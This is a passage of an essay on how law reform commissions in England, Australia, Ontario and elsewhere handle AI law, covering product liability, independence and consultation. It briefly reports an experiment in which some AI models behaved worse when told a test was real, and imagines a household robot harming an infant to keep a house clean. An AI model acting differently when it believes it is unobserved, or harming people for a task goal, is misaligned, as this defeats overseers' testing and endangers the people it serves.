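Some of the uncertainty may not need legislation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how existing law applies to new technology, drafted one on AI and took comments until 13 February 2026. The draft covers negligence, defective products, professional advice and false statements by chatbots, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that people and businesses can be liable for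 harm linked to AI in a range of contexts. If courts agree, existing law will turn out to cover some situations that looked like gaps only because nobody had yet brought a case.

### The product liability proposals

The commission moved from questions to proposals on 8 October 2026, when it opened a consultation on defective products that runs until 14 January 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the final report is expected in October 2027.

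Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer must compensate people injured by its defective products, even if it took every care. Parliament made liability strict because consumers rarely know how a product works or what went wrong in the factory. But the Law Commission's *Product liability* explains that lawmakers designed the Act around tangible products, and that claimants have found defects hard to prove in technically complex cases.

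**What counts as a product.** The 1987 Act covers goods and electricity, which leaves it unclear whether downloaded software is included. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) included the question of whether the definition should cover software supplied in intangible form. The commission now proposes that it should, and that AI systems should count whether they are supplied inside a machine, on a disc or over the internet. The definition would also cover design features of social media and other online platforms. American courts have reached different results without a clear rule. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026), the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc notes that one state classified an online gambling application as a product and another state did not.

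**What counts as a defect.** A product is defective if it is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". The commission found uncertainty about what courts should consider when applying this test, and proposes a clearer and more structured framework. AI makes this harder because, as Duffourc points out, a traditional product has a fixed condition, such as a badly fitted wire, while an AI product shows "behavior". The law has standards for the behaviour of people and companies but not of products. For example, a chatbot may answer a medical question safely a thousand times and dangerously once. A court could compare it with a careful doctor, with rival chatbots or with a patient's chances of finding good advice alone, and its verdict might depend on which comparison it chose. Even with a well-structured framework, someone must still decide how much safety people may expect,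 which is the same question the commission left to ministers in the vehicles review.

The commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. A court would treat the product as defective unless the producer proved otherwise. The commission also proposes a "risk-sharing mechanism", presumably to stop the whole loss from falling on one side when neither can establish what happened. The case for the presumption is strong where the producer holds all the technical evidence and the claimant cannot afford an expert. Producers can reply that they may be no more able than the claimant to explain an opaque model, so a presumption would make them liable for unexplained harm as well as for defects. Much will depend on what counts as "exceptional". Most serious AI claims could qualify if ordinary machine-learning opacity is enough. Otherwise, the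 presumption may help few of the people it seems intended for.

The European Union's new directive uses more specific triggers. According to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*, it presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant information, the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or an obvious malfunction causes the damage. The directive will apply to products that reach the market after December 2026, so companies that sell in both places may soon have to meet the European standard anyway.

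Unlike a kettle, an AI system keeps changing after it is supplied, as developers update it and other businesses retrain it for their own purposes. The commission wants to clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply, and proposes to restart the time limit on claims when a producer makes such a modification. The threshold for a substantial modification will be difficult to set. If it is too low, the time limit for a frequently updated system might never expire, and if it is too high, a company could transform its product without taking on new responsibility.

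At present, a producer's liability for an injury ends ten years after it supplied the product, even if the injury has not yet appeared. The commission would extend this limit, known as the long-stop, to 25 years for latent harm. For example, an AI system that miscalculates radiation doses could cause a cancer that doctors find fifteen years later. The longer limit would let the patient claim, but it would help little unless someone had kept the version of the system that calculated the doses.

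The commission also proposes to allow compensation for lost or corrupted data, create a new framework for psychiatric harm, and make online marketplaces and warehousing firms potentially liable. Its key proposals do not cover money lost through an AI system's bad advice, which remains mostly a matter of contract and negligence law.

### One injury under the present law and the proposals

In *AI and the Law*, the Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The manufacturer had tested the robot rigorously and followed every applicable standard. Nobody knows whether the robot mistook the child for rubbish or calculated that the house would stay cleaner without a child in it.

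The family could sue in negligence. The manufacturer might argue that it could not have foreseen the accident, since the robot had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. That argument would probably fail, because the law requires only that the general risk be foreseeable, and it is obvious that a machine moving around a home might hurt an infant in some way. As the commission puts it, "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". But the family must also show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, so they would lose if it had taken all reasonable precautions.

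A claim under the 1987 Act does not require proof of carelessness. The robot is a physical product, and people can reasonably expect a household robot not to injure a baby, so the family has a fair chance even if it cannot explain how the robot went wrong. But suppose the fault came from software that the family downloaded a year after buying the robot. The Act's test is whether the product was safe when it was supplied, and a producer has a defence if the defect did not exist then. The manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe when supplied and that the download was not a product. The family's claim might then fail because the software was downloaded later instead of being supplied with the robot.

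Under the proposals, the software would be a product and the download would be a supply. If the update changed the robot substantially, the rules on modification would help identify who was responsible. If the evidence was exceptionally difficult, the court could presume a defect, and the manufacturer would have to prove that the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect. A family that had bought from an overseas seller might be able to claim against the online marketplace instead.

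The manufacturer could still escape liability, because the commission would keep the existing defences, with changes to make them work for digital products. One defence protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A manufacturer with an enormous record of clean tests would certainly raise it. How the commission rewrites that defence may matter as much to the infant as the presumption does, because a broad version would bring back the liability gap.

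### Harder questions

Product liability suits a law reform commission because Parliament made the main political choice in 1987, when it decided that producers should be liable without proof of fault. The commission must still balance the interests of consumers and businesses, but it does so within that policy. Governments have settled far less about the most powerful AI models.

| Question | Law | Technical fact | Political choice |
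|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training powerful models | Who needs a licence, which activities fall within the country's jurisdiction, what penalties and appeals apply | Whether computing power or any other measure tracks danger; whether inspectors could detect a breach | How much growth and scientific benefit to give up for less risk |
| Mandatory safety testing | Who must test and disclose, how to protect secrets, who is liable for a false report | Whether test results predict behaviour in use | How much risk is acceptable, and who pays for testing |
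| Release decisions | Who decides, who must prove what, how a developer can appeal | What the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, whether anyone can withdraw it later | Whether benefits to users justify risks to everyone else |
| Military use | How the law of armed conflict applies, which commander or official is responsible | Whether the system can tell soldiers from civilians in battle | Whether to use such weapons when an enemy might |

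A proposal to limit AI training would probably fail the first question of the commission's test, because no established body of law on the subject is working badly. Much of the demand for limits comes from a feeling that something must be done, which may be entirely justified but is not itself a legal problem. If a government decided to introduce licences, the commission could design them, as it designed the authorisation scheme for self-driving cars, but it would need engineers to tell it what to measure.

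Mandatory testing is closer to the commission's experience. The duty of candour from the vehicles scheme could cover a developer's test results, but it would not ensure that the tests are any good. The Law Commission cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic on 16 advanced models, in which some behaved worse when told that the test environment was real. A statute can oblige a developer to run such tests and report the results truthfully, but lawyers cannot tell from them how a model will behave once customers are using it.

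Military use of AI is the poorest fit for a law reform commission. Most of the law of armed conflict comes from treaties and international custom, while the English commission's duty is to review the law of England and Wales. It could examine when a soldier or civilian may sue the Ministry of Defence over an autonomous weapon, but it could not settle whether Britain should have the weapon. A public consultation would also be poorly suited to discussing what the weapon can do.

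Some lawyers have made a broader case for commissions. Sir Leslie Scarman, the English commission's first chair, wrote in 1969 that it could make a "valuable contribution to the resolution of social problems" if it remained aware of its limits, as the Law Commission recalls. He thought it could draw on the social and economic sciences through research and consultation. Green likewise argues that an impartial body can reach clear conclusions on divisive subjects without losing public trust. Both arguments support taking on controversial AI questions, but neither man proposed that commissioners should decide how much risk a country accepts. Viscount Dilhorne objected in 1965 that policy belongs to Parliament, and his objection applies fully to that decision.

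The commission's own ambitions for AI are narrower than Scarman's words would allow. Its example of a possible future project devoted to AI was civil or criminal liability for what an AI system does or fails to do. Ministers can keep even a plainly legal question for themselves if enough money is at stake and feelings are strong enough. For example, the government ran its own consultation on whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, and the dispute then delayed a data bill in Parliament.

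In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises the freedom of large developers to pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. The committee thinks responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent harm, and calls on the government to act immediately. The 1987 Act already stops a producer from contracting out of its liability to an injured person, but businesses can still move the cost among themselves by contract. A commission could work out when the law should override such contracts.

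The government has also begun to build on the product liability review. In its October 2026 Budget, it promised to consult on who should be liable for cyber breaches caused by insecure technology (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). Ministers had not said whether they meant claims for compensation, statutory duties on software companies, or both. The commission could draft either, but the choice would determine whether victims or regulators enforce the law.

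Legal design can also involve a hidden political choice. Suppose a government asked a commission only for a fair procedure for releasing powerful models. If nobody could establish whether a model was safe, it would stay off the market if the developer had to prove safety, but would be released if the regulator had to prove danger. Lawyers routinely deal with the burden of proof, but the commission could not recommend who should bear it until ministers had said whether they would rather risk blocking a safe model or releasing a dangerous one.

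## Independence from government

A law reform commission that waits for ministers to make the political choices also lets them influence what it studies. Nearly every commission calls itself independent, but independence includes several protections, and a commission may have only some of them.

### Five parts of independence

Legal existence covers how easily a government can abolish the commission. Appointments covers who picks its members, and money covers who funds it and how easily they can stop. Choice of subject covers whether the commission can investigate something ministers would prefer to leave alone, and freedom over conclusions covers whether it can then recommend what it thinks right. The ratings below are rough.

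| Commission | Legal existence | Appointments | Money | Choice of subject | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Strong: only Parliament can abolish it | Fairly strong: minister appoints, but a judge must chair | Moderate: one ministry, topped up by departments | Moderate: commission and department can each refuse | Strong |
| Australia (federal) | Strong: statute | Moderate: government appoints | Moderate: federal grant | Weak: Attorney-General decides | Strong |
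| Ontario | Weak: agreement only | Strong: mostly outside government | Moderate: relies on legal bodies | Strong: own board decides | Strong |
| Canada (federal) | Strong on paper: statute | Moderate: cabinet appoints | Weak: government stopped it in 2006 | Fairly strong: must consult the minister | Strong |
| New Zealand | Strong: statute | Moderate: ministers advise on appointments | Moderate: government funding | Fairly strong: can start its own projects | Strong |
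| India | Weak: government order for a fixed term | Weak: government appoints | Weak: government funding, no statute | Moderate: shared with government | Moderate: no statute protects it |

The commissions differ least in how independent they are in reaching their conclusions. A minister who controls a commission's budget and which subjects it studies has little need to interfere with its reports.

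### England and Wales: a judge in the chair

Parliament would have to pass another Act to abolish the English commission, because the 1965 Act states that "there shall be" one. Unlike New Zealand's law, the Act does not call the commission independent, so its independence depends a good deal on the people who run it. Under a 2007 amendment, the chair must be a judge of the High Court or Court of Appeal. Judges have to stay independent of commercial interests as well as ministers. The chair's salary comes from the court service rather than the commission's budget. Court of Appeal judges are also Privy Counsellors, and ministers must answer a Privy Counsellor's letters. The Law Commission records that an earlier chair advised Green to treat the threat of such a letter as a powerful tool, especially if the letter might become public.

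The Lord Chancellor appoints the chair and the other commissioners after an open competition. A panel that usually includes the current chair recommends candidates, and in practice the Lord Chancellor also consults the Prime Minister's office. Green sees a risk that a minister could veto a suitable candidate for political reasons, though he gives no example. He also notes that the process can take so long that a post stands empty. In 2025 a former commissioner had to lead the commercial law team, which handles digital assets and product liability, until a permanent commissioner arrived in September.

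New Zealand does not require the president of its law commission to be a judge. Australia's federal commission noted Judith Collins's arrival as president in its July newsletter (ALRC, 2026). She had been Attorney-General in the government that appointed her. She knows how a cabinet works, which may help her commission's reports win cabinet approval. But anyone with a complaint about that government's use of AI could fairly ask whether a recent minister should lead an inquiry into it.

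Green, the English commission's chair, describes its independence as "functional". Staff talk to departments all the time about new projects, terms of reference and progress, while the commissioners decide which projects to accept and what to recommend. When outsiders have asked how a body this close to government can stay independent, he has answered that the five commissioners, none of them civil servants, are confident enough to know which line not to cross. That relies more on the commissioners' character than on rules, and Green is describing his own institution.

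The official secrets review offers some support for it. Officials warned that some of the commission's provisional conclusions could endanger the lives of intelligence operatives, and the commissioners were reluctant to approve a report on the officials' word alone. The two members of the team who eventually saw the classified material used it to check hypothetical cases that the government had supplied for publication.

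Ministers have more control over which subjects the commission studies. The Lord Chancellor has always had to approve its programmes, but approval did not commit ministers to act, and in the 2000s departments left a growing number of reports unanswered. Protocol support was meant to make approval a stronger commitment by requiring the department to declare a serious intention to reform. The department can still reject the recommendations, and commissioners can refuse a project they think unsuitable.

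This arrangement is sensible for old law that works badly. It suits early advice less well, because a department can hardly intend to fix a problem it does not yet believe exists. The government supported the projects on self-driving vehicles and aircraft because it wanted those industries to grow. Without such support, the commission can still publish a discussion paper like *AI and the Law*, but cannot run a full project.

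### When departments pay for projects

The Ministry of Justice began cutting the English commission's budget in 2010, and by the time Green became chair in 2018 the budget was about 46% of its 2010 level. In cash terms, core funding fell from £4.1 million in 2009–10 to £1.9 million in 2019–20. The commission made up the shortfall by asking departments to pay for the projects they wanted, which brought in £1.8 million in 2018–19, nearly half of its total budget. One benefit was that departments took more interest in the results of projects they had paid for.

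Relying on paid work from departments left the commission less free to choose its projects. In 2011 it started work on misconduct in public office, the offence that covers officials who abuse their position, but then shelved the project for three years because paid work had taken priority. When it launched its thirteenth programme in 2017, only four of the fourteen projects had money from a department, and the other ten were to proceed "if and when resources permit". Staffing suffered too, because a lawyer hired for a two-year project naturally started looking for another job before it ended. Losing that lawyer would be a serious setback in AI work, which requires learning the technology as well as the law.

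The commission later also paused its planned work on administrative review, the process by which officials reconsider decisions about members of the public. After landslides at disused coal tips, the Welsh Government had asked it for urgent advice on regulating them. The choice was defensible, since some tips lay above towns and villages, but both projects set aside concerned the accountability of officials. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern. However, no department has much reason to pay for closer scrutiny of officials, and a project on public bodies' use of AI would involve scrutiny of that kind.

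Green says he signed a new funding agreement with the Lord Chancellor in 2019, although a later chapter of the same book dates it to 2020. The Ministry of Justice would provide the whole operating budget and try to recover the cost of particular projects from the departments concerned. The chair told a parliamentary committee that the commission would no longer rely on income from those departments. The commission moved more lawyers to permanent contracts and took on broad reviews of contempt of court and criminal appeals. But the agreement also mentions pausing or slowing work for departments that have contributed nothing, if the ministry has more pressing work.

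The latest accounts suggest that the Law Commission relies less on departmental money than it did, but still needs it. In 2025–26 core funding was £5.16 million and running costs, excluding accommodation, were £6.69 million. Contributions from departments and the Welsh Government more than covered the gap, and the commission returned £577,000 to the ministry. On those figures, the contributions came to about £2.1 million, which is more in cash terms than in 2018–19 but now under a third of the commission's income. The commission describes this as a "mixed funding model" and warns against "over reliance on volatile income streams". Core funding is about a quarter higher than in 2009–10, but prices have risen considerably more. Because any surplus returns to the ministry, the commission cannot save for a subject that nobody wants to sponsor.

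Even so, the government has agreed to at least one uncomfortable subject. The fourteenth programme, which took a long time to settle, includes automated decision-making by public bodies. Australia's federal commission had asked for much the same project almost six years earlier.

### Australia's missing inquiry into automated decisions

The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) has a judge as president, but the Attorney-General controls its references, including their timing. The ALRC's *Terms of Reference* for its surrogacy review record that the deadline was moved back six weeks to September 2026. Governments may also bargain with each other over the terms. The federal, state and territory governments shared the cost of a review of human tissue law and worked out its terms together, according to a statement by Dreyfus, then Attorney-General.

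In December 2019 the ALRC suggested a programme of its own for the first time, according to the published description of its *The future of law reform*. The ALRC's *Report Launch* statement listed topics including defamation, press freedom, financial services regulation, and "automated decision making and administrative law". The programme would go ahead only if the Attorney-General accepted it.

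The timing was very good, because a few days earlier the government had consented to court orders declaring invalid a debt it had claimed under the Robodebt scheme. The scheme used averaged income figures to decide that people on welfare had been overpaid, and it reportedly sent out around 470,000 debt notices. According to the notes to the orders, the fault lay in assumptions that the available information did not support, rather than in automation. But automation allowed officials to repeat the mistake on an enormous scale.

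Many people wanted the inquiry. That same month the Australian Human Rights Commission proposed that the government engage the ALRC to examine accountability for decisions informed by AI. The ALRC held four online seminars on its suggestions in 2020, and the one on automated decisions attracted the most registrations, 691. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor, called the proper use of automation "the question of our age" and wanted the inquiry to cover administrative law and also how governments buy such systems. Others thought it should include private companies, since governments contract out so many services. The ALRC's *The Future of Law Reform Update* (2020), which sets out these views, also reports that the Attorney-General had by then referred one of the five suggested inquiries, the one on financial services.

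The inquiry into automated decision-making (ADM) seems never to have taken place. In July 2023 a royal commission found that Robodebt had been unlawful and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. The government accepted the recommendation and gave the work to its own Attorney-General's Department. The department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In April 2026 the department was still developing the framework, which it intended to be technology-neutral, according to the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026). In July 2026 the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a ministerial statement, listed the framework among the things to be done. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament who had introduced her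 own bill to create a framework, complained on 7 September that the government's "still doesn't exist" (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026).

It is hard to say how much an ALRC inquiry would have changed. It would have come too late to prevent Robodebt, and the government already had advice. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* cites a 2004 report on automated administrative decisions by another advisory body, the Administrative Review Council.

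But an inquiry that began in 2020 could have reported well before the next dispute. Since November 2025, a compulsory software tool has assigned older Australians a level of care funding, and human assessors cannot override it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions. It also reports that the information commissioner's office checked 23 agencies authorised by law to use automated decision-making and found that only four disclosed using it.

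A department that writes the rules for its own government's software has an interest in keeping them convenient, and the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) would have had much less interest in doing so. But under Australian law, the minister in charge of that department also decides whether the ALRC may examine those rules.

### Ontario's agreement

The Law Commission of Ontario does not need a minister's permission to take on a project. It was established in 2007 and operates under an agreement among the Law Foundation of Ontario, the province's law society, its law deans, Osgoode Hall Law School and the Attorney General's ministry. It is based at Osgoode, which is part of York University in Toronto. The Law Foundation, a major funder, gets its money from interest on the accounts in which lawyers hold their clients' funds. The ministry was among the early funders, so the commission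 was not set up entirely apart from government, but a board drawn largely from the legal institutions chooses its projects.

That board has used its freedom to work on AI. In October 2020, while the ALRC was explaining that four of its suggestions were still waiting, the Law Commission of Ontario published a paper on the use of algorithms in American criminal justice and the lessons for Canada. It has since published papers on AI at each stage of a criminal case, followed by a final report. It has also produced a tool for assessing how an AI system affects human rights. The criminal justice work deals with police and prosecutors, who are part of the state, and a similar project in England would have needed Protocol support.

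The arrangement also has weaknesses. No statute requires the commission to exist, and the funders could let the agreement lapse. The Law Foundation's income falls when interest rates fall, which can hurt a research budget as much as a political decision can. A government may also feel no need to read a report it did not request.

### Closures and revivals

Canadian lawyers had good reason to look for money outside government, because governments there closed or stopped funding three law reform commissions in the 1990s. The federal government closed its first commission early in the decade. In 1996 Ontario closed the commission it had set up in 1964. British Columbia withdrew its commission's funding the next year, and people connected with that body started an independent law institute to carry on the work.

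Canada's second federal law commission seemed well protected by the Law Commission of Canada Act 1996, but in 2006 a new government cut off its funding while leaving the Act in force. Canada then had no working federal law commission until 2023, and during those years machine learning moved from laboratories into everyday use. The commission has since resumed work, and Jerome (2026), in *Law Commission of Canada issues annual report, provides project updates*, noted the release of its annual report in July.

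Governments generally presented these closures as savings, so it is hard to prove that any were punishment for unwelcome advice. Whatever the motive, the threat of closure can discourage a commission from giving such advice. A commission costs little, but no interest group campaigns for it. A statute prevents sudden abolition but not a gradual loss of funds. Having several funders is safer than having one, provided they don't all depend on the same source of income.

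India's government does not need to close its law commission, because the commission expires at the end of each term. One term ended in August 2018. The government ordered the next in February 2020 but did not appoint a chair until November 2022, so India had no working commission to consult on AI for about four years.

### Independence from industry

AI companies, like ministers, have an interest in AI law. The English commission has real protections against direct influence by these companies. It takes no private income, so a company cannot pay for a project there, and its commissioners must avoid conflicts of interest.

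Commercial influence can also reach a commission through the government. The unit that asked for the self-driving vehicles review exists partly to help that industry develop. The 2019 funding agreement lists "supporting and facilitating technological and digital development" among the benefits that can justify a project, along with fairness and access to justice. Green cites an estimate that automated vehicles could be worth £52 billion to the UK by 2035, and says that the commission's framework could help to open the market. This is not improper, but the value of opening a market is easier to put in a business case than the value of preventing a harm. A project to restrain a profitable use of AI might therefore look less worthwhile than one to encourage it.

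The vehicles report shows little sign of capture by industry, since it recommended criminal penalties for companies that hide safety information. Green also writes that "vested interests" who disliked certain recommendations have spread disinformation about the commission's reports.

Ontario's commission has to protect its independence from a different industry, the legal profession. Software that drafts contracts or advises tenants competes with lawyers, whose institutions fund the commission. If it recommended tight limits on such software, a developer could reasonably ask whom the limits protected. English commissioners don't depend on the profession for money, but all of them come from it.

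### The risk of being ignored

R. J. Sutton warned in 1967 that the English commission's independence would be "costly indeed" if its work turned out to be of academic interest only. The Law Commission largely agrees, and says that no law reform agency could justify its existence without concrete changes in the law. On this view, the Commission needs Protocol support to be useful, even if that support limits its independence.

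A close relationship with ministers did not guarantee action. The reports that departments left unanswered in the 2000s came from projects that ministers had approved or requested. Independence can also make advice more useful to a minister. David Allison, a former chair of Resolution, an association of family lawyers, wrote that his members saw government consultations as serving the policy of the day and put much more effort into answering the commission's. He was giving his opinion for an official review of the commission and clearly supported it, but his point is fair because ministers already have officials who can tell them what they want to hear.

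How much independence a commission needs on AI depends on whose behaviour would have to change. Product liability reform needs a department that will find time for a bill, so it helps to have that department's commitment early. But where the government itself uses the AI, as in welfare or policing, requiring that commitment lets the body under scrutiny veto the project. Green says of good reports in general that each one "lurks as a continuing pressure point". Even if ministers ignore a report on the government's own use of AI, it may still do some good, because courts, journalists and opposition parties can use it.

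New Zealand comes closest to combining the two aims, because its commission can start its own projects and the Cabinet has a process for considering every report. England could move in that direction if the government agreed to relax the Protocol and let the commission spend a small part of its core funding on subjects that no department supports. A medium-sized project would take roughly 7% of one year's core budget. The government might well not respond to the resulting report for some years.

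## How commissions consult, and what they may miss

A commission has to find out how the law and the technology work in practice, and it does this mainly by consultation. The 1965 Act obliges the Law Commission of England and Wales to consult only the UK's other law commissions, but it consults much more widely, partly to gather evidence and partly because its members are unelected. Ministers and Parliament can rely on its proposals with more confidence if the people concerned have already had a chance to criticise them.

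### How the English commission consults

A project team first talks informally to individuals and organisations that use the law or live with its effects, often 50 to 100 of them. The team working on the confiscation of criminals' profits spoke to 128. Sometimes the commission also publishes a call for evidence before it has formed a view. It did this for crypto-tokens and other digital assets because technologists and a few specialist lawyers held most of the knowledge, and even the trade press had not recorded it. A team studying how companies build and test AI systems would probably face the same difficulty.

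For a large subject, the commission may publish issues papers, shorter documents that each deal with one topic. The commission and its Scottish counterpart published eleven on insurance contracts and used the replies to prepare three full consultation papers.

Commissions tend to get more useful answers from provisional proposals, which are specific reforms they favour but have not settled on, than from general questions. If a commission asks how the law should treat digital assets, people can reply with broad hopes, but if it proposes a definition, they have to say what is wrong with it. In 2022 the English commission proposed criteria for a new category of property that would include some digital assets, and strong responses from consultees led it to change its final recommendations. When the commission knows too little to propose anything, it asks an open question. In its project on intimate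 images, for example, it asked whether a new offence should cover pictures that only some religious groups regard as intimate.

People normally have three months to respond. Meanwhile the team holds meetings and looks for groups that might not otherwise take part. It held public events on surrogacy in ten cities, and it found software developers and crypto traders through the social media they used.

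The length of the papers can put people off. The digital assets paper ran to 529 pages, and some consultees have complained about the length of others. The commission therefore publishes summaries, sometimes with fewer questions. The summary for the intimate images project had 17 questions, compared with 47 in the full paper, and drew six times as many responses. However, people who use an easier form may reply without reading the full paper. After its consultation on weddings, the commission concluded that many respondents had probably not known there was a paper explaining the present law.

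### Weighing the responses

Staff read every response in full and group the answers by question and theme. The Law Commission says responses are "weighed, not counted". One good argument can change a recommendation wherever it comes from, although the commission gives more weight to responses from people with relevant knowledge or experience. It treats the view of an organisation with 1,000 members as more significant than one person's, but not 1,000 times as significant.

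The commission can drop a proposal that most consultees support if the evidence counts against it. In 2016 it proposed changes to the rules that decide which of several competing interests in land takes priority. Most consultees agreed, but their evidence showed that the existing rules caused few problems, so the commission dropped the idea. It explains in its final reports why it has accepted or rejected the main views, and often publishes the responses or an analysis of them, so outsiders can compare the provisional proposal, the criticism and the final recommendation.

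Pressure groups sometimes give their supporters a form to send in. If the commission receives 500 identical forms, it treats them as a sign of strong feeling, not as 500 separate arguments. Its consultation on hate crime drew nearly 2,500 responses, many from people who opposed such laws altogether. Some of them even rejected free speech protections that they might have been expected to welcome. The commission became more cautious than in its consultation paper, but it did not reject a reform just because it lacked majority support.

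The commission's 2023 account of its methods covers these campaigns but not submissions written by AI. The rule about weighing responses should still help, because a thousand AI-written versions of one argument are still one argument. But staff can recognise a copied form at a glance, while a language model can word every letter differently, so someone has to read them all to find that they make the same point. Invented experiences are a more serious danger, because the commission relies on people's accounts of how the law has affected them, some of them anonymous, and a false account may look just like a true one. Its teams already go back to some consultees to clarify their answers, and could use the same calls to check that an important witness exists.

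### Australian and Ontario practice

Australia's federal commission has traditionally asked for comments twice, first on an issues paper containing questions and then on a discussion paper containing proposals, before publishing its final report. The English commission usually does the earlier work in private and publishes one full consultation paper, although the self-driving vehicles review had three. A second round lets people correct a proposal that has changed, but it takes time and means asking busy people for help again.

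The Law Commission of Ontario's AI in Criminal Justice project began much like an Australian inquiry. In April 2025 the commission published an introduction and four issue papers. *Introduction and Summary* (Thomas and Fritsch, 2025) explains that the papers contain questions but no specific recommendations. The commission's *Executive Summary and Consultation Questions* (2025) groups those questions under eleven headings, including prohibited uses, disclosure, bail and access to justice.

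The commission asked people from across the criminal justice system to write the papers:

| Subject of the paper | Authors |
|---|---|
| Police use of AI | The commission's own counsel, Ryan Fritsch |
| Assessing risk in bail, sentencing and reoffending | A Legal Aid Ontario lawyer and a law professor |
| Trials and appeals | An official from the Ministry of the Attorney General and a defence lawyer |
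| Oversight | Staff from the privacy commissioner's office, Legal Aid Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission |

This was a sensible way for a small commission to learn, but it meant that some authors were writing about their own employers' interests. Legal Aid Ontario pays for the defence of people who cannot afford a lawyer, and five of the final recommendations concern access to justice and the system's capacity. Pairing a ministry official with a defence lawyer for the paper on trials was a good safeguard, because each was likely to notice what the other took for granted.

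A 13-member committee gave outside advice. In April 2025 six of its members worked for Ontario ministries, including one who also sat on the commission's board. The others came from the courts, the Toronto police, universities and the Canadian Human Rights Commission. By October 2026, according to the Law Commission of Ontario, the committee still had 13 members, but only four worked for ministries. It had gained two members from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and one from Legal Aid Ontario. The committee was therefore better placed to challenge the state at the end of the project than when the issue papers listed its members.

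The commission then held two roundtables. The Law Commission of Canada paid for the first, which was held in Vancouver on 26 June 2025 and dealt with police use of facial recognition. The second, in Toronto on 14 August, dealt with evidence. *AI Evidence in Criminal Justice* (Fritsch, 2025) reports that 32 people attended the Toronto meeting, including representatives of the judiciary, prosecutors, police, defence lawyers, privacy and human rights agencies, academics and public interest advocates. They met for half a day under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, so a police officer or prosecutor may speak more frankly.

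### From the Toronto discussion to the recommendations

The Law Commission of Ontario published its final report, *AI in Criminal Justice*, on 22 October 2026. Several of the report's 29 recommendations closely resemble what people said in Toronto.

Recommendations 21 to 24 call for special rules on evidence that AI has created or enhanced. The Toronto participants had worried about Canadian laws on electronic and business records. Courts generally presume that such records are sound, and if they presumed the same of AI output, they might never examine whether the system was reliable or biased. Fritsch cites a 2024 murder trial in Washington State in which the judge excluded an AI-enhanced video because the software had added detail that did not exist. The participants suggested treating AI evidence as a separate class with its own disclosure rules.

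The participants also discussed at length the draft proposals that a subcommittee on Ontario's civil court rules had made in July 2025. The subcommittee proposed that anyone relying on AI evidence should identify the software and its training data, and show that the software gives valid and reliable results. If the other side claimed that the evidence was fabricated, the court would exclude it unless the party relying on it showed that its value as proof outweighed the harm it might do. The participants agreed that these proposals would be an important precedent for criminal cases.

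Recommendations 16 to 20 include a public registry of AI systems in criminal justice and a dedicated body to supervise them. The registry is an obvious answer to a complaint people had made in Toronto, that hardly anyone kept track of how much AI was in use in criminal proceedings. Neither the public nor the institutions fully knew which systems were in use or whether anyone had evaluated them.

These similarities do not prove that the roundtable produced the recommendations. The commission had already asked about disclosure and oversight in its issue papers, and the participants used an argument from one of those papers, that lawsuits take years to catch up with technology. The participants may have confirmed what the commission already thought. In England, the Law Commission publishes provisional proposals, so readers can often tell when consultees have changed its mind. Ontario's issue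 papers contained no such proposals, and under the Chatham House Rule no one may reveal who argued for what.

The approach may also have made disagreements harder to see. The Law Commission of Ontario found "broad consensus" on the need for clear legal standards, meaningful oversight and safeguards. But police and defence lawyers can both support clear standards while wanting very different ones. One of the harder questions in Toronto was whether prosecutors should meet stricter standards for AI evidence than the defence, because the state has more money and expertise. If the commission had published a specific proposal on that point in 2025, each side would have had something to object to.

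### Who was absent

The published lists of authors and committee members include nobody from a company that makes AI systems, and Fritsch's description of the Toronto participants mentions none. However, Law360 Canada's *Law Commission of Ontario seeking answers on use of AI* lists industry representatives among the people the commission wanted to hear from, and gives 7 July 2025 as the deadline for written submissions. A written submission is a weaker way to take part than writing an issue paper or sitting on the committee.

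The commission had reason to keep suppliers at a distance, since they want to sell their products to the police, but it could have found independent engineers instead. The committee's professors came from law, sociology and criminology, and its most technical member by job title was the Toronto police's chief information security officer. The project was therefore much better at finding out how AI affects a criminal case than at finding out how the systems work.

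This matters for the rules on disclosure. The participants in Toronto noted that "disclosure" of an AI system might cover its source code, training data, test results, developers' notes and earlier versions. A defence lawyer can explain why an accused person needs to challenge the system, but an engineer could say which of those records would reveal a fault and which would give the defence too much useless material to read.

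People who had faced prosecution had no named place on the committee either, although defence lawyers and advocates could speak about their interests. The Law Commission argues that on some subjects the views of a member of the public with direct experience deserve more weight than those of a legal expert. For instance, someone wrongly identified by facial recognition software might know how hard it was to find out that the police had used it.

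### How lawyers learn about the technology

The gap in expertise begins with the commissioners, who in England and Wales must by statute be judges, practising lawyers or legal academics. Ontario has no such statute, but the Law Commission of Ontario's *Our Team* (2025) describes a staff with skills in law, public policy and consultation.

The English commission brings in outside knowledge partly through advisory panels, which it sets up for many projects, including the one on digital assets. Team members put questions to the panel at meetings or by email and share the direction of their thinking, but the commissioners make the decisions. The commission does not pay panel members, and reckons that a single meeting can represent thousands of pounds' worth of experts' time. This saves the commission money but favours people whose employers can spare them. A large AI developer can easily lend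 an engineer for an afternoon, whereas an independent researcher may have to give up paid work to attend.

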